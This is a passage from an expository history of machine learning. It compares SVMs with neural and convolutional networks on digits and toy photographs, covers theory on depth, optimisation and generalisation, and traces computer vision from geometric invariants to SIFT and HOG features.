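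The classifier has the form f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). Each term compares the new input x with one training example xᵢ, so a function that needs a million terms needs at least a million training examples. The Gaussian kernel is also local, in that K(x, xᵢ) is close to zero unless x is near xᵢ, so each example mostly affects predictions in its own neighbourhood.

Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux used this form to prove lower limits on the number of examples needed. They started from an earlier theorem that a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width, as a function of one variable, crosses zero at most 2k times. So if some straight line through the input space crosses the boundary between the classes 2k times, the classifier needs at least k support vectors. A wavy boundary that crosses a line 19 times needs at least 10, even if a short formula describes the wave. But Bengio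 and LeCun pointed out that a learner needs only a good approximation, and a much smoother boundary may do almost as well if few examples lie near the true one.

Their most extreme example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. An XOR gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. For 20 bits, 19 of these gates arranged in a tree five levels deep compute the parity, because each gate reduces the number of remaining bits by one. In a circuit with only two levels, an OR of many ANDs, each AND checks whether certain bits have certain values. Every AND must check all 20 bits, because one that left a bit out would accept two strings that differ only in that bit, and one of them would have the wrong parity. The circuit therefore needs a separate AND for each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 odd strings.

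Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved that a sum of Gaussians of one fixed width, each centred on a bit string, needs at least 2^(d−1) terms to compute the parity of d bits. For 20 bits, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel would need at least 524,288 support vectors, so its training set would have to include at least half of all possible strings.

Parity is better evidence for learning features than for depth. Bengio and LeCun noted that 21 Gaussians are enough for 20 bits if training can move their centres, although the training problem is then no longer convex. A network with a single hidden layer of 20 on-off units can also compute parity. Each hidden unit turns on when the string has at least a certain number of 1s, from one to 20, and the output unit combines the results. Bengio and LeCun based their case for depth on a 1987 theorem by Johan Håstad about circuits of AND and OR gates. At every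 depth, some functions that a small circuit can compute require an exponentially large circuit if it has one layer fewer.

Training may not find a small network even when one exists. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that gradient-based methods struggle to learn parity over an unknown subset of many bits, because the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is right. Parity is therefore hard for SGD as well as for local kernels.

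Whether vision resembles parity is an empirical question, but Bengio and LeCun used examples to argue that it is difficult in some of the same ways. If the letter W moves sideways across an image, a pixel in its lower half changes from white to black and back four times. A shifted U may share fewer pixels with the original U than an unshifted O does, so a kernel that compares pixels can give the O a higher similarity score. Suppose a picture contains two small shapes, each of which can appear in any of 1,000 places. A classifier that matches whole images needs a template for each of the million combinations, while one that detects each shape separately needs only 2,000 small detectors.

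The dimension of the data makes the problem worse. For a wide class of local methods, if n examples give a certain accuracy with one input, the same accuracy with d inputs takes on the order of n^((4+d)/5) examples. A task that needs 1,000 examples with one input would need about 250 trillion with 20. This estimate can be far too pessimistic. If the examples lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface within the input space, the number that some of these methods need depends on the surface's dimension rather than d. An expert can also design a better kernel. For bits written as +1 and −1, parity is the product of all the bits, so an expert who knew this could supply the product as a feature and leave the program one weight to learn. Bengio and LeCun objected that this takes new human work for every task.

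### Why a crude optimiser can win

SVM training comes with a guarantee of reaching the global minimum of the training objective. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, a paper presented in 2007, asked how much that precision is worth. They divided a classifier's excess error, meaning its expected loss on new data minus the lowest possible, into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

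The approximation error is the excess loss of the best classifier in the chosen family. For 3s and 7s, it is the excess loss caused by allowing only flat boundaries. The estimation error comes from having limited training examples, since the classifier that fits them best is usually not the best one for new images. Earlier theory was mostly about these two errors. The optimisation error is the further loss from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum.

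If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the program can run until the optimisation error is negligible. Bottou and Bousquet called this small-scale learning. In large-scale learning, computing time runs out before the program has used all the examples, so a program that spends less time on each example can use more of them.

They compared ordinary gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step, with a version of SGD that uses one. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, gradient descent takes about κ·log(1/ρ) steps and SGD about νκ²/ρ, where κ and ν are constants that depend on the problem. Suppose both constants are 10 and there are a million examples. Ignoring other constant factors, gradient descent reaches ρ = 0.01 after about 46 passes through the data, or 46 million gradient computations on single examples. SGD needs about 100,000, so it doesn't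 have to use the whole training set. But at ρ = 0.000001, gradient descent needs fewer than SGD, about 138 million compared with a billion.

Such precision is seldom useful. If the limited training set adds about 0.01 to the error, reducing the optimisation error from 0.01 to a millionth at most halves the sum of the two, and the time is better spent on more examples. Bottou and Bousquet concluded that stochastic methods generalised best on large problems "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

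Their analysis assumes a fixed family of linear models and a smooth convex loss, and it compares upper limits on the error for large problems. It therefore doesn't prove that SGD works on neural networks. But it weakened an argument for SVMs, because even when a problem is convex, finding the exact minimum may not be worth the time. In 2018, the paper won the Test of Time award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Facebook AI Research, 2018).

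### Small weights instead of few weights

The VC bound was vacuous for large networks, yet these networks often worked well with far fewer training examples than weights. Bartlett first presented an explanation at a conference in 1996 and published it in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998).

In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett considers networks of smooth, bounded units in which the magnitudes of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. With high probability, such a network's error rate on new examples is at most the proportion of training examples that it misclassifies or classifies correctly with a margin below γ, plus a term. This term depends on A, γ, the number of layers, the range and number of the inputs, and the number of training examples, but not on the number of hidden units.

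The proof replaces the VC dimension with a measure that counts only differences larger than a chosen scale. If the weights into the output unit add up to at most A, the unit's total input is essentially A times a weighted average of the hidden units' outputs. This average can be approximated by sampling k hidden units at random, favoring those with larger weights. The typical error in the total is then proportional to A/√k, however many hidden units there are, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. A huge network with small weights therefore behaves much like a small network.

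Bartlett's result supported weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown much. Practitioners already used both. The result also provided an argument for neural networks similar to the one SVM researchers had made from margins.

Bartlett had found a plausible reason why large networks could generalise, but nobody could use it to predict a particular network's error. His bound gave no better numerical guarantee than the margin bounds for SVMs. With 60,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of failure, its extra term exceeds 100 per cent once the scale-sensitive dimension passes about 100. For a network with one hidden layer, his limit on that dimension grows as the sixth power of A, so doubling the allowed weights multiplies it by 64. With a second hidden layer, the factor is 4,096. According to *Size-Independent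 Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017), most later bounds based on the size of the weights still depended strongly on depth, often exponentially.

### Local minima and saddle points

Researchers still feared bad local minima. In his 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun argued that gradient descent is unreliable mainly when a network is just large enough for its task. He recommended making the network much larger than necessary and discouraging needless complexity, for example with weight decay. He said that large networks have many local minima, but that many of them are equivalent and training gives consistent results. He offered this as practical experience, without a proof.

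Theorists knew of one favourable case. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that if a network has one hidden layer and no non-linear operations, every local minimum of its squared error is a global minimum, under mild conditions on the data. The smallest example is again f(x) = abx with x = 1 and y = 1, which now has the loss (1 − ab)². Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, but this is a saddle point, because the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. The only other points where both slopes are zero have ab = 1, and the loss there is 0. Gradient descent from almost any starting point therefore reaches the global minimum if its steps are small enough.

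Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddle points are also the main obstacle in large non-linear networks. A local minimum has to curve upwards in every direction, and if each of 1,000 directions curved up or down by the toss of a coin, the chance of that would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Real curvatures aren't independent, so the group relied on results about random functions from statistical physics and on measurements of small networks. They found that the higher the loss at a point where every slope was zero, the more directions curved downwards there.

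In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues related the loss of a network to a model of disordered magnets. In that model, the local minima of large systems lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. They trained networks of different sizes on small digit images from many random starts and found that the results varied less as the networks grew. The derivation depends on assumptions that the group admitted were unrealistic, such as that the input doesn't affect which paths through the network are active. The experiments don't need these assumptions, but they cover only small networks and an easy task. In another 2015 paper, Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe trained several modern networks and computed the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. The loss usually fell steadily along this line.

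Later proofs dealt with gradient descent itself. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent from a random start almost certainly brings the squared training error to zero if the network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer and no two inputs are parallel. The required width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. For 60,000 images, this is about 5 × 10²⁸ hidden units before counting other factors, so the theorem covers no network that anyone has trained. In networks this wide, the features hardly change during training, and the network behaves almost like a kernel method.

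Bad minima do exist in smaller networks, even under favourable conditions. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir generated data from a network with one hidden layer and trained another network of the same size to reproduce it. They proved with a computer's help that local minima worse than the global one exist when there are between 6 and 20 hidden units, and in their experiments gradient descent often got stuck in them. Adding one or two hidden units made this happen much less often, consistent with LeCun's advice to use a larger network than necessary.

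## Head-to-head tests of SVMs and neural networks, 1992 to 2007

Many of the people who developed SVMs and convolutional networks worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and tested their methods on the same handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes, Vapnik and nine others compared the methods in a 1995 paper. The results of this and later comparisons depended heavily on how much knowledge of images the researchers built into each method, and on how many examples each method could handle.

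### Handwritten digits

The usual test was MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images that LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. The American standards institute NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read, so a bad score might have been due more to the change of writers than to the method. LeCun and colleagues therefore drew half of each set from each source and made sure that no writer's digits appeared in both sets.

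An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, given only the pixel values, gets 1.4 per cent of the test digits wrong. In experiments published in 1998, a plain network with two layers of weights and 300 hidden units got 4.7 per cent wrong. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, reduced the error of such a network to 1.6 per cent with 800 hidden units and the cross-entropy loss. They thought part of the improvement might be due to faster computers, which now let them make hundreds of passes through the data.

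The SVM was still ahead, with 140 mistakes to 160, but the difference is small. If the two classifiers had 70 mistakes in common, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. Even so, someone who preferred SVMs in the late 1990s could cite good measurements as well as theorems.

Convolutional networks did better than either. In his 2007 talk, LeCun listed an error of 0.80 per cent for one trained on the original images. But these networks start with an advantage because, unlike plain networks and Gaussian SVMs, they use the fact that some pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the 784 pixels of every image in the same way, a plain network retrained on the shuffled images would do exactly as well as before, as Simard and colleagues point out. So would a Gaussian SVM, because shuffling doesn't change the distance between two images. But shuffling would destroy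 the strokes and edges that a convolutional network's small grids of weights can detect.

Researchers can also supply knowledge of images by training on altered copies, since a digit moved one pixel to the left is still the same digit. Copying all 60,000 images would make an SVM's training problem far larger. In *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996) copied only the support vectors, because the other examples have no effect on the boundary. They trained an SVM, altered copies of its support vectors, and trained again on the support vectors and their copies. In Cortes and Vapnik's digit experiments, no classifier had more than about 2,760 support vectors. Shifting each in eight directions would give fewer than 25,000 examples, including the originals, compared with 540,000 for the whole training set.

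In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (1996), Burges and Schölkopf reduced the error from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent in this way. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reached 0.56 per cent, using shifts of up to two pixels on digits they had first straightened.

Simard and colleagues tried a more complex distortion, meant to imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Their program gave every pixel a random displacement, smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and then scaled them up. Too little smoothing turned the digit into noise, and too much only shifted the whole image. The researchers chose the settings using 10,000 images held back from the training set, and tried only the best settings on the test set.

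SVM researchers adopted these elastic distortions too. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007) trained an SVM on about eight million distorted digits with a single processor. LeCun's slides *Deep Learning* (2008) listed an error of 0.67 per cent for an SVM trained on distorted digits. The table shows these results as percentages of test digits misclassified.

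| Method | Original images | Shifts and other simple distortions | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Plain two-layer network | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Different groups produced these figures, and the SVMs used different kernels, so small differences mean little. Elastic distortions helped the plain network about as much as switching to a convolutional network did. With simple distortions, the best SVM and the convolutional network performed almost equally well. The best convolutional network misclassified 16 fewer images out of 10,000 than the best SVM, which is hardly enough to show which approach to machine learning is better.

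### Photographs of toys

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) introduced a harder test, the NORB image collection, in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. It showed 50 toys, ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted all the toys the same green and used grey-scale images, so that only shape could distinguish the categories. Two cameras side by side took pairs of pictures from 324 directions under six kinds of lighting. Five toys from each category were used for training and the other five for testing, so a classifier had to recognise toys that were absent from its training data.

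In the simplest version, the uniform set, each toy stands in the centre of a plain background. The training set has 24,300 image pairs of 18,432 numbers each. A Gaussian SVM had not converged on them after several days, so LeCun and colleagues trained it on smaller images, or on a summary of 95 numbers for each pair, and got error rates between 12.6 and 13.9 per cent. Convolutional networks trained on the full images had error rates of 6.6 to 6.8 per cent. A faster program, which divided the work among several processors, later trained the SVM on the full images. In his talk, LeCun reported error rates of 11.6 per cent for this SVM and 5.8 per cent for a convolutional network.

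In the cluttered set, the toys appear on random backgrounds with another toy near the edge of the picture. Their position, size, angle, brightness and contrast also vary, and pictures with no toy in the centre form a sixth category. There are 291,600 training examples, so the SVM's dual problem involves about 85 billion products. In 2004 LeCun and colleagues could not train an SVM on this set, while their convolutional network had an error rate of 16.7 per cent. By 2007 an SVM had been trained, and its error rate on the 58,320 test examples was 43.3 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for an improved network. Random guessing would give an error rate of 83 per cent.

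Bengio and LeCun's argument about local kernels predicts this kind of failure. Changing the background changes most of the pixels, so two pictures of the same truck can differ more, pixel by pixel, than pictures of a truck and an aeroplane on similar backgrounds.

LeCun then removed the last layer of the trained network and trained an SVM on the outputs of the layer below, which reduced the error rate to 5.9 per cent. An SVM trained on pixels had made 43.3 per cent errors, so the drop of 37 points came from using the network's features as input. The full network had made 7.8 per cent errors, so replacing only its last layer with an SVM improved the result, and convex training of the final decision did not reduce accuracy. The SVM trained on pixels had failed on the cluttered pictures because distances between pixels were a poor guide to what the pictures showed.

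The 5.9 per cent result does not separate the contribution of feature learning from that of the convolutional design, which was in place before training. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues list an error of 0.89 per cent for a large convolutional network with random features and 0.62 per cent for one whose features were learned without labels. Even the network with random features did much better than the Gaussian SVM, which had an error of 1.4 per cent. On digits, at least, the design seems to have contributed more than feature learning, although the classifiers on top also differed.

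### Changing only the loss

The contest on NORB changed several things at once: the features, the shape of the training loss and the built-in knowledge of images. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, kept the SVM with its kernel and its preference for wide margins, and changed only the loss. They replaced the hinge loss with a ramp loss. If z is y·f(x), the ramp loss is

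max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, s − z),

where the user picks s, a number below 1. With s = −1, it equals the hinge loss until z falls to −1, where both are 2, and stays at 2 from there on. An example with z = −3 has a hinge loss of 4 and a ramp loss of 2. The flat part makes the loss non-convex, even though f is still linear in the weights.

The ramp loss was meant to reduce the number of support vectors. At the SVM's minimum, the weight vector is a sum of training examples, each multiplied by the slope of its loss. The slope of the hinge loss is zero only for examples classified correctly and outside the margin, so every misclassified training example becomes a support vector. Steinwart had proved that, as the training set grows, the proportion of support vectors approaches twice the lowest error rate possible with the kernel's features. If that error rate is 10 per cent, about a fifth of a very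 large training set will be support vectors. The slope of the ramp loss is also zero when z, the example's label (+1 or -1) times the classifier's output, is below a chosen threshold s, so badly misclassified examples are not support vectors.

To minimise the new loss, Collobert and colleagues split it into a convex part and a concave part, then replaced the concave part with its tangent at the current solution. This leaves a convex problem much like ordinary SVM training. The program solves it, recomputes the tangent at the new solution, and repeats until nothing changes. The loss never rises between rounds, and the procedure always stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop at a solution that isn't the global minimum.

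In one test, they gave 10 per cent of the training examples wrong labels and trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. The new classifier had 601 support vectors instead of 3,317, and the test error was 0.5 per cent with either loss. About 730 of the 7,329 training examples had wrong labels, so at least some of these cannot have been support vectors in the new classifier. On Adult, a larger dataset drawn from census records, the number of support vectors fell from 11,347 to 4,588 and the error from 15.1 to 15.0 per cent. On two artificial datasets, the number of support vectors fell by only about an eighth, and the error did not change.

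If the procedure starts from an ordinary SVM solution, training takes longer than for the ordinary SVM alone, but less than twice as long. Collobert and colleagues made it faster by starting from an SVM trained on a fraction of the data. Training then ran more than twice as fast as a standard SVM on the digits and more than four times as fast on Adult, with a test error no higher than the standard SVM's.

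The non-convex method had a larger advantage for SVMs that also use unlabelled examples. Then-recent convex methods for training these SVMs were limited to a few hundred examples, because their computing time grew at least as the fourth power of the number of examples. The non-convex method's time grew roughly as the square, and Collobert and colleagues ran it with 40,000 unlabelled digits.

This is good evidence that convexity can increase computing time, and it is cleaner than the evidence from NORB because so little else changed. It is only weak evidence that non-convex losses improve accuracy. Collobert and colleagues noted that earlier work had also found only modest improvements, and that the theoretical case for them had weakened. A 2003 theorem had established fast convergence to the lowest possible error with a non-convex loss, but Steinwart and Clint Scovel then proved comparable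 rates for the convex hinge loss under similar assumptions.

### LeCun's case against insisting on convexity

LeCun used most of these results in his talk of December 2007. He accused the researchers around NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, of an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He thought they saw convexity as a virtue in any new model and had trouble moving beyond SVMs, logistic regression and a few related methods. People in speech and handwriting recognition, he said, used non-convex models because those models worked better. Simard and colleagues had already reported that having the words "neural networks" in a title was associated with a lower chance of acceptance at NIPS.

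LeCun based the accusation on tasks such as vision and speech. He thought that a program for these tasks has to learn features in several layers, from simple to complex, and that training such layers inevitably makes the loss non-convex. He repeated the objection that approximation theorems for kernels don't limit the size of the SVM, and argued that people who insisted on convexity often ended up with an enormous model or with training time that grew as the square or cube of the number of examples. He offered the cluttered toys as proof that these problems were real, and commented that the convex loss and the VC bounds "don't seem to help".

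LeCun also said, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." Taken literally, this is too strong, because no experiment can refute a correct theorem, and none of the NORB results contradicted one. The guarantee of a global minimum in training is compatible with 43.3 per cent errors on new pictures, and a vacuous VC bound is compatible with an error rate of 7.8 per cent or almost any other. The experiments did contradict an inference that people had drawn from the theorems, that a method without guarantees was a poor choice. LeCun put this better in the same part of the talk, when he said that the theory is inadequate if the evidence suggests something that nobody can prove.

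LeCun's example was SGD, which had no good guarantees for neural networks but worked better than the alternatives in practice. He still asked people to look "aggressively" for the missing guarantees, and to use theory to widen the range of methods they tried instead of narrowing it.

In support, he cited Collobert and colleagues as showing that a non-convex loss improves both the accuracy and the speed of an SVM, but they had found that it clearly improved speed and left accuracy about the same.

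### Whether the comparisons were fair

LeCun's table of MNIST results was also incomplete. Its best SVM has an error of 0.80 per cent, although DeCoste and Schölkopf had published 0.56 five years earlier. With their result included, the convolutional networks' lead on digits shrinks from a half to less than a third. The public version of MNIST may also have slightly disadvantaged SVMs. It centres each digit by its centre of mass, and LeCun and colleagues note that SVMs do better when digits are centred by bounding box instead.

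On NORB, the convolutional network had knowledge of images built into its design, whereas the SVM had a general-purpose kernel. An SVM with a kernel designed for images would have been a fairer opponent. A supporter of networks can reasonably reply that the same convolutional design is useful for digits, toys and faces, with training finding the particular features, while kernel designers may have to start again for each task. But if so, good design deserves credit along with the willingness to train with a non-convex loss, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

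The comparisons also depend on how much work went into each method. Between 2004 and 2007, LeCun's group cut the error of its convolutional network on the cluttered toys from 16.7 to 7.8 per cent. On MNIST, the error of plain two-layer networks fell by two-thirds between 1998 and 2003. These improvements within one family of methods are larger than many of the gaps between families. An SVM has fewer settings to adjust, but if each run takes days, researchers can try only a few of them.

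Some people suspected that convolutional networks worked only when experts built them. LeCun put the objection on a slide as "Only Yann can do it" and answered it by citing Mike O'Neill, who had published his own digit recogniser on a website for programmers. Simard and colleagues had also deliberately left out most of the specialised tricks and still got their 0.4 per cent error rate.

Developers of convolutional networks built NORB, and they wrote in 2004 that an important goal was to point out the limitations of SVMs and similar methods on large, varied datasets. They took some care to be fair, removing differences in size, colour and texture that might have favoured one method and warning that the uniform set was unrealistically easy for SVMs because the lighting was the same in training and testing. Still, they used a large set of shapes on changing backgrounds, where their own theory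 predicted that SVMs would do worst. The gap on the cluttered set is far too large to be due to luck with individual pictures, but the test images show only 25 different toys, a small sample of the objects in the world.

Another dataset gave the opposite result. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories, and the usual test allows 30 training images per category. LeCun reported in 2008 that a convolutional network trained only on these labelled images got 20 per cent of the test images right. Two years earlier, Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce had got about 65 per cent right with an SVM whose kernel compared hand-designed image features. With some 3,000 training images, the hand-designed features were much better than those the network could learn. LeCun had said in his talk that supervised convolutional networks worked well for object recognition with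 few categories and many training examples, and he hoped that training on unlabelled images would make up for a shortage of labels.

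## How computer vision moved from geometry to benchmarks

The hand-designed features that beat LeCun's network on Caltech-101 came from computer vision, the field that tries to infer from images what was in front of the camera. Vision researchers also preferred theory, but their theory was geometry and physics rather than convex optimisation. They wrote equations for how light, surfaces and a lens produce an image. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, recall the hope that a computer running these equations would find the same structures that people see.

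### Recognition as geometry

In the early 1960s Lawrence Roberts wrote a program that found the edges of blocks in a photograph, matched them to a library of solid shapes, and drew the scene from a different viewpoint. Mundy's *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era* recounts how researchers spent the next three decades trying to extend this approach to curved, cluttered and partly hidden objects. Many of their programs used a hand-made three-dimensional model of each object and searched for a position and angle at which the model's edges lined up with edges in the image. Mundy and Dan Thompson wrote one that detected aircraft at airfields with 99 per cent accuracy in extensive tests. When they loosened the tolerance for a match, it also reported aircraft that weren't there. In one picture, it matched the edges of a bright pavement to the edges of wings.

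By the end of the 1980s, many researchers wanted programs that could learn an object from one or two pictures instead. They put their hopes in geometric invariants, which are numbers that can be computed from an image and don't depend on the viewpoint. The best known is the cross ratio of four points A, B, C and D on a straight line:

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD).

Suppose a machine part has four marks at 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. Their cross ratio is (2 × 2)/(1 × 3) = 1.33. A photograph taken at an angle might show them at 0, 15, 24 and 30 pixels, but their cross ratio, (24 × 15)/(9 × 30), is still 1.33. A program that has stored this number can recognise the part without knowing where the camera was. Mathematicians had worked out the complete theory for flat objects in the nineteenth century.

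For solid objects, several researchers independently proved that no such number exists in general. Suppose a formula gives a set of points in space the same value from every viewpoint. If one point slides along a camera's line of sight, that camera's picture doesn't change, so the value can't change either. Other camera positions allow slides in other directions, and a few slides can take any point anywhere. The formula therefore gives every arrangement of that many points the same value and can't distinguish between them.

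The proof assumes that the points can move freely. In many objects they can't, and researchers went on to find invariants for polyhedra and for surfaces of rotation such as vases. They had more trouble with ordinary photographs. An invariant uses as few points or lines as possible, so nothing averages out the errors. If the program places the third mark at 23 pixels instead of 24, the cross ratio rises to 1.44, which would be right for a part whose third mark is at 1.86 centimetres. The program also has to decide which lines belong together. One common invariant needs five lines, and an image with 100 line segments contains about 75 million groups of five. Some edges don't appear at all. If light falls on a block from midway between two of its faces, both look equally bright and the edge between them vanishes.

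Mundy reports that by 1995 programs based on invariants could reliably recognise about half a dozen solid objects in somewhat cluttered scenes, and that researchers had begun to realise the programs wouldn't get much better. The theorems were correct, but they assumed that a program already had the right lines, and finding those lines was most of the problem.

Another geometric method, the aspect graph, lists all the distinct views of an object so that a program can plan its search in advance. But Harry Plantinga and Charles Dyer showed theoretically that the number of views of an object with n faces can grow as fast as n⁹, so doubling the faces can multiply the views by 512. Critics gave the example of a golf ball, where each dimple adds a huge number of views that differ in unimportant ways.

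In 1996 researchers compared an invariant-based program called MORSE with SLAM, a set of programs from Shree Nayar's group that used no model of shape. SLAM took many pictures of each object from different angles and in different light, compressed each picture to a few numbers, and identified a new image by finding the closest match. The test objects were surfaces of rotation, which suited MORSE because they have invariants. Sceptics also expected SLAM to fail when something hid part of the object. Neither program clearly won, and both coped with a little occlusion but did badly with a lot. A draw in a test expected to favour MORSE was a good result for SLAM, which could learn any object automatically from pictures.

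### Reconstruction from several photographs

Much the same mathematics worked very well on a different task. In 1992 Richard Hartley and Olivier Faugeras began applying projective geometry to several pictures of one scene. A point in the first picture could lie anywhere along a line of sight, and the second camera sees this line of sight as a line across its own picture. The matching point must be somewhere on that line. If x and x′ are the two image positions, each written as (column, row, 1), the condition is

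x′ᵀFx = 0,

where F is a 3 by 3 matrix that is the same for every point in the scene. Each pair of matching points gives one equation for the nine entries of F. Only their ratios matter, so eight pairs are normally enough to find F, even if nobody knows where the cameras were.

Two photographs of a building may have thousands of matching points, so a program can compute the fundamental matrix F from a small random sample of matches and count how many of the others agree with it. The program repeats this many times and keeps the F with the most agreement. This works because false matches rarely agree with one another. The program can then work out where the cameras and the points were, and adjust all the positions together to reduce the remaining error. In 2009, *Building Rome in a Day*, a project led by Sameer Agarwal, used such methods to reconstruct landmarks from about 150,000 tourist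 photographs in less than a day. *cvpaper.challenge in 2016* (Kataoka, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2017), a survey of more than 1,600 vision papers, counts the project among the field's clear achievements.

Reconstruction suited the mathematics better than recognition did. The theorem describes the task itself, its main assumption (that the scene doesn't move) is nearly true of buildings, and thousands of matches make up for errors in any one of them. Recognition had no comparable theorem to describe what makes something a chair. But Mundy also thinks that researchers on invariants would have done better with flat objects if they had estimated the change of viewpoint from all the available features at once, as reconstruction programs do. He writes that they didn't because they "considered [it] bad form" to want to know anything about the viewpoint.

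### The argument over testing

Vision researchers had been complaining about their own standards of evidence for years. In 1986 Price wrote in *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better (No You Can’t)…* that the field had too much to read and "a dearth of good evaluations and comparisons". In the same year Robert Haralick published *Computer Vision Theory: The Lack Thereof*, which explored several theories of matching and how to compare them, according to *3.6 Computer Vision Meta Discussions* in the VisionBib bibliography.

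Haralick wanted better theory and better tests, and saw them as parts of the same job. In *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, he blamed a "cultural deficiency". People had published algorithms to show that a task was possible, but hardly anyone had measured how well the algorithms worked. An engineer combining several published algorithms therefore couldn't predict how the whole system would behave. For example, if a program finds each line in an image 90 per cent of the time and the next stage needs five particular lines, it will have all five only 59 per cent of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

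Haralick's remedy was a strict protocol. The researcher describes a set of ideal images, a random process that damages them, and a formula for how bad an error is. The researcher then varies the amount of damage systematically and records how the error grows. Haralick distinguished small disturbances that affect all the data from large ones that affect a small part of it, such as an object hiding a corner of another. Algorithms that were nearly perfect on the first kind often failed on the second.

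Ramesh Jain and Thomas Binford started a wider debate in 1991 with *Ignorance, Myopia, and Naivete in Computer Vision Systems*, an article about the failure to build systems that worked in general. VisionBib's *3.6.2 Dialogs, Discussions and Debates* lists four replies in the same issue and a fifth later that year. Thomas Huang wrote *Computer Vision Needs More Experiments and Applications*, and Kevin Bowyer and J. P. Jones wrote *Revolutions and Experimental Computer Vision*. Michael Snyder also replied, as did Yiannis Aloimonos and Azriel Rosenfeld.

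Researchers did start testing more, but they mostly collected ordinary photographs, labelled them, and counted mistakes. This is much easier than Haralick's approach of modelling everything that can go wrong with an image, and it makes methods easy to rank, but it gives less information about when a method will fail.

### Hand-designed features and SVMs

David Lowe, who had worked on matching geometric models in the 1980s, introduced SIFT in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999). SIFT describes small patches of an image instead of whole outlines. It blurs the image by different amounts and picks points that stand out from their surroundings at some level of blur. It then rotates the patch around each point to a standard direction and divides it into a 4-by-4 grid. In each cell, it records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. It rescales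 the resulting 128 numbers to cancel differences in contrast. According to *Scale Invariant Feature Transform* (Lindeberg, 2012), the result doesn't change if the image is shifted, rotated or resized, and changes little with moderate differences in perspective or lighting.

Lowe's program recognised an object by finding several matching patches that agreed on the object's position, size and angle. It still used geometry, but only to check matches. It no longer had to find complete outlines first, and it could recognise partly hidden objects in cluttered scenes in under two seconds.

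In an account quoted in LeCun's *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, Lowe says that two leading vision conferences, ICCV and CVPR, rejected earlier versions of the paper in about 1997 and 1998. He then put more emphasis on the complete system, and ICCV accepted the paper in 1999, but only for a poster session. By then Lowe had concluded that vision researchers didn't care about the method, and he applied for a patent with industrial uses in mind. In 2011 ICCV gave the paper its award for lasting influence. The longer journal version had more than 12,000 citations by that time, according to *ICCV Test-of-Time Award* (2011), an announcement by Lowe's university, UBC.

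LeCun argued that these rejections held the field back by several years, and that people accepted SIFT only after Lowe demonstrated it recognising objects in real time. The delay is hard to verify because the rejected versions differed from the one that became famous, and without the reviews nobody can tell whether the reviewers overlooked good results or asked for better ones.

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs adapted the idea to finding pedestrians. Their method, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into a grid and records the directions of the edges in each cell. These records form a list of 3,780 numbers, and a linear SVM uses them to classify the window as containing a person or not. Dalal and Triggs tried many variations of each step and kept what worked best. HOG produced less than a tenth as many false alarms as the best earlier detector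 of a competing type.

To classify whole photographs, researchers borrowed the bag-of-words method from text analysis. A program collects SIFT descriptors from many images and sorts them into, say, 1,000 clusters, called visual words. It then counts how often each word occurs in a photograph and passes the 1,000 counts to an SVM. The counts don't record where each word occurred, so a face with its eyes and mouth swapped gets almost the same counts as a normal one. The method worked surprisingly well, given that researchers had spent decades on the exact arrangement of parts. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce restored some of the layout by counting words separately in different regions of the image. Their method got about 65 per cent right on Caltech-101.

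These systems combined an SVM with features that people had chosen largely by trial and error, so the guarantee of a global minimum applied only to the last step, training the SVM.

### The PASCAL challenge

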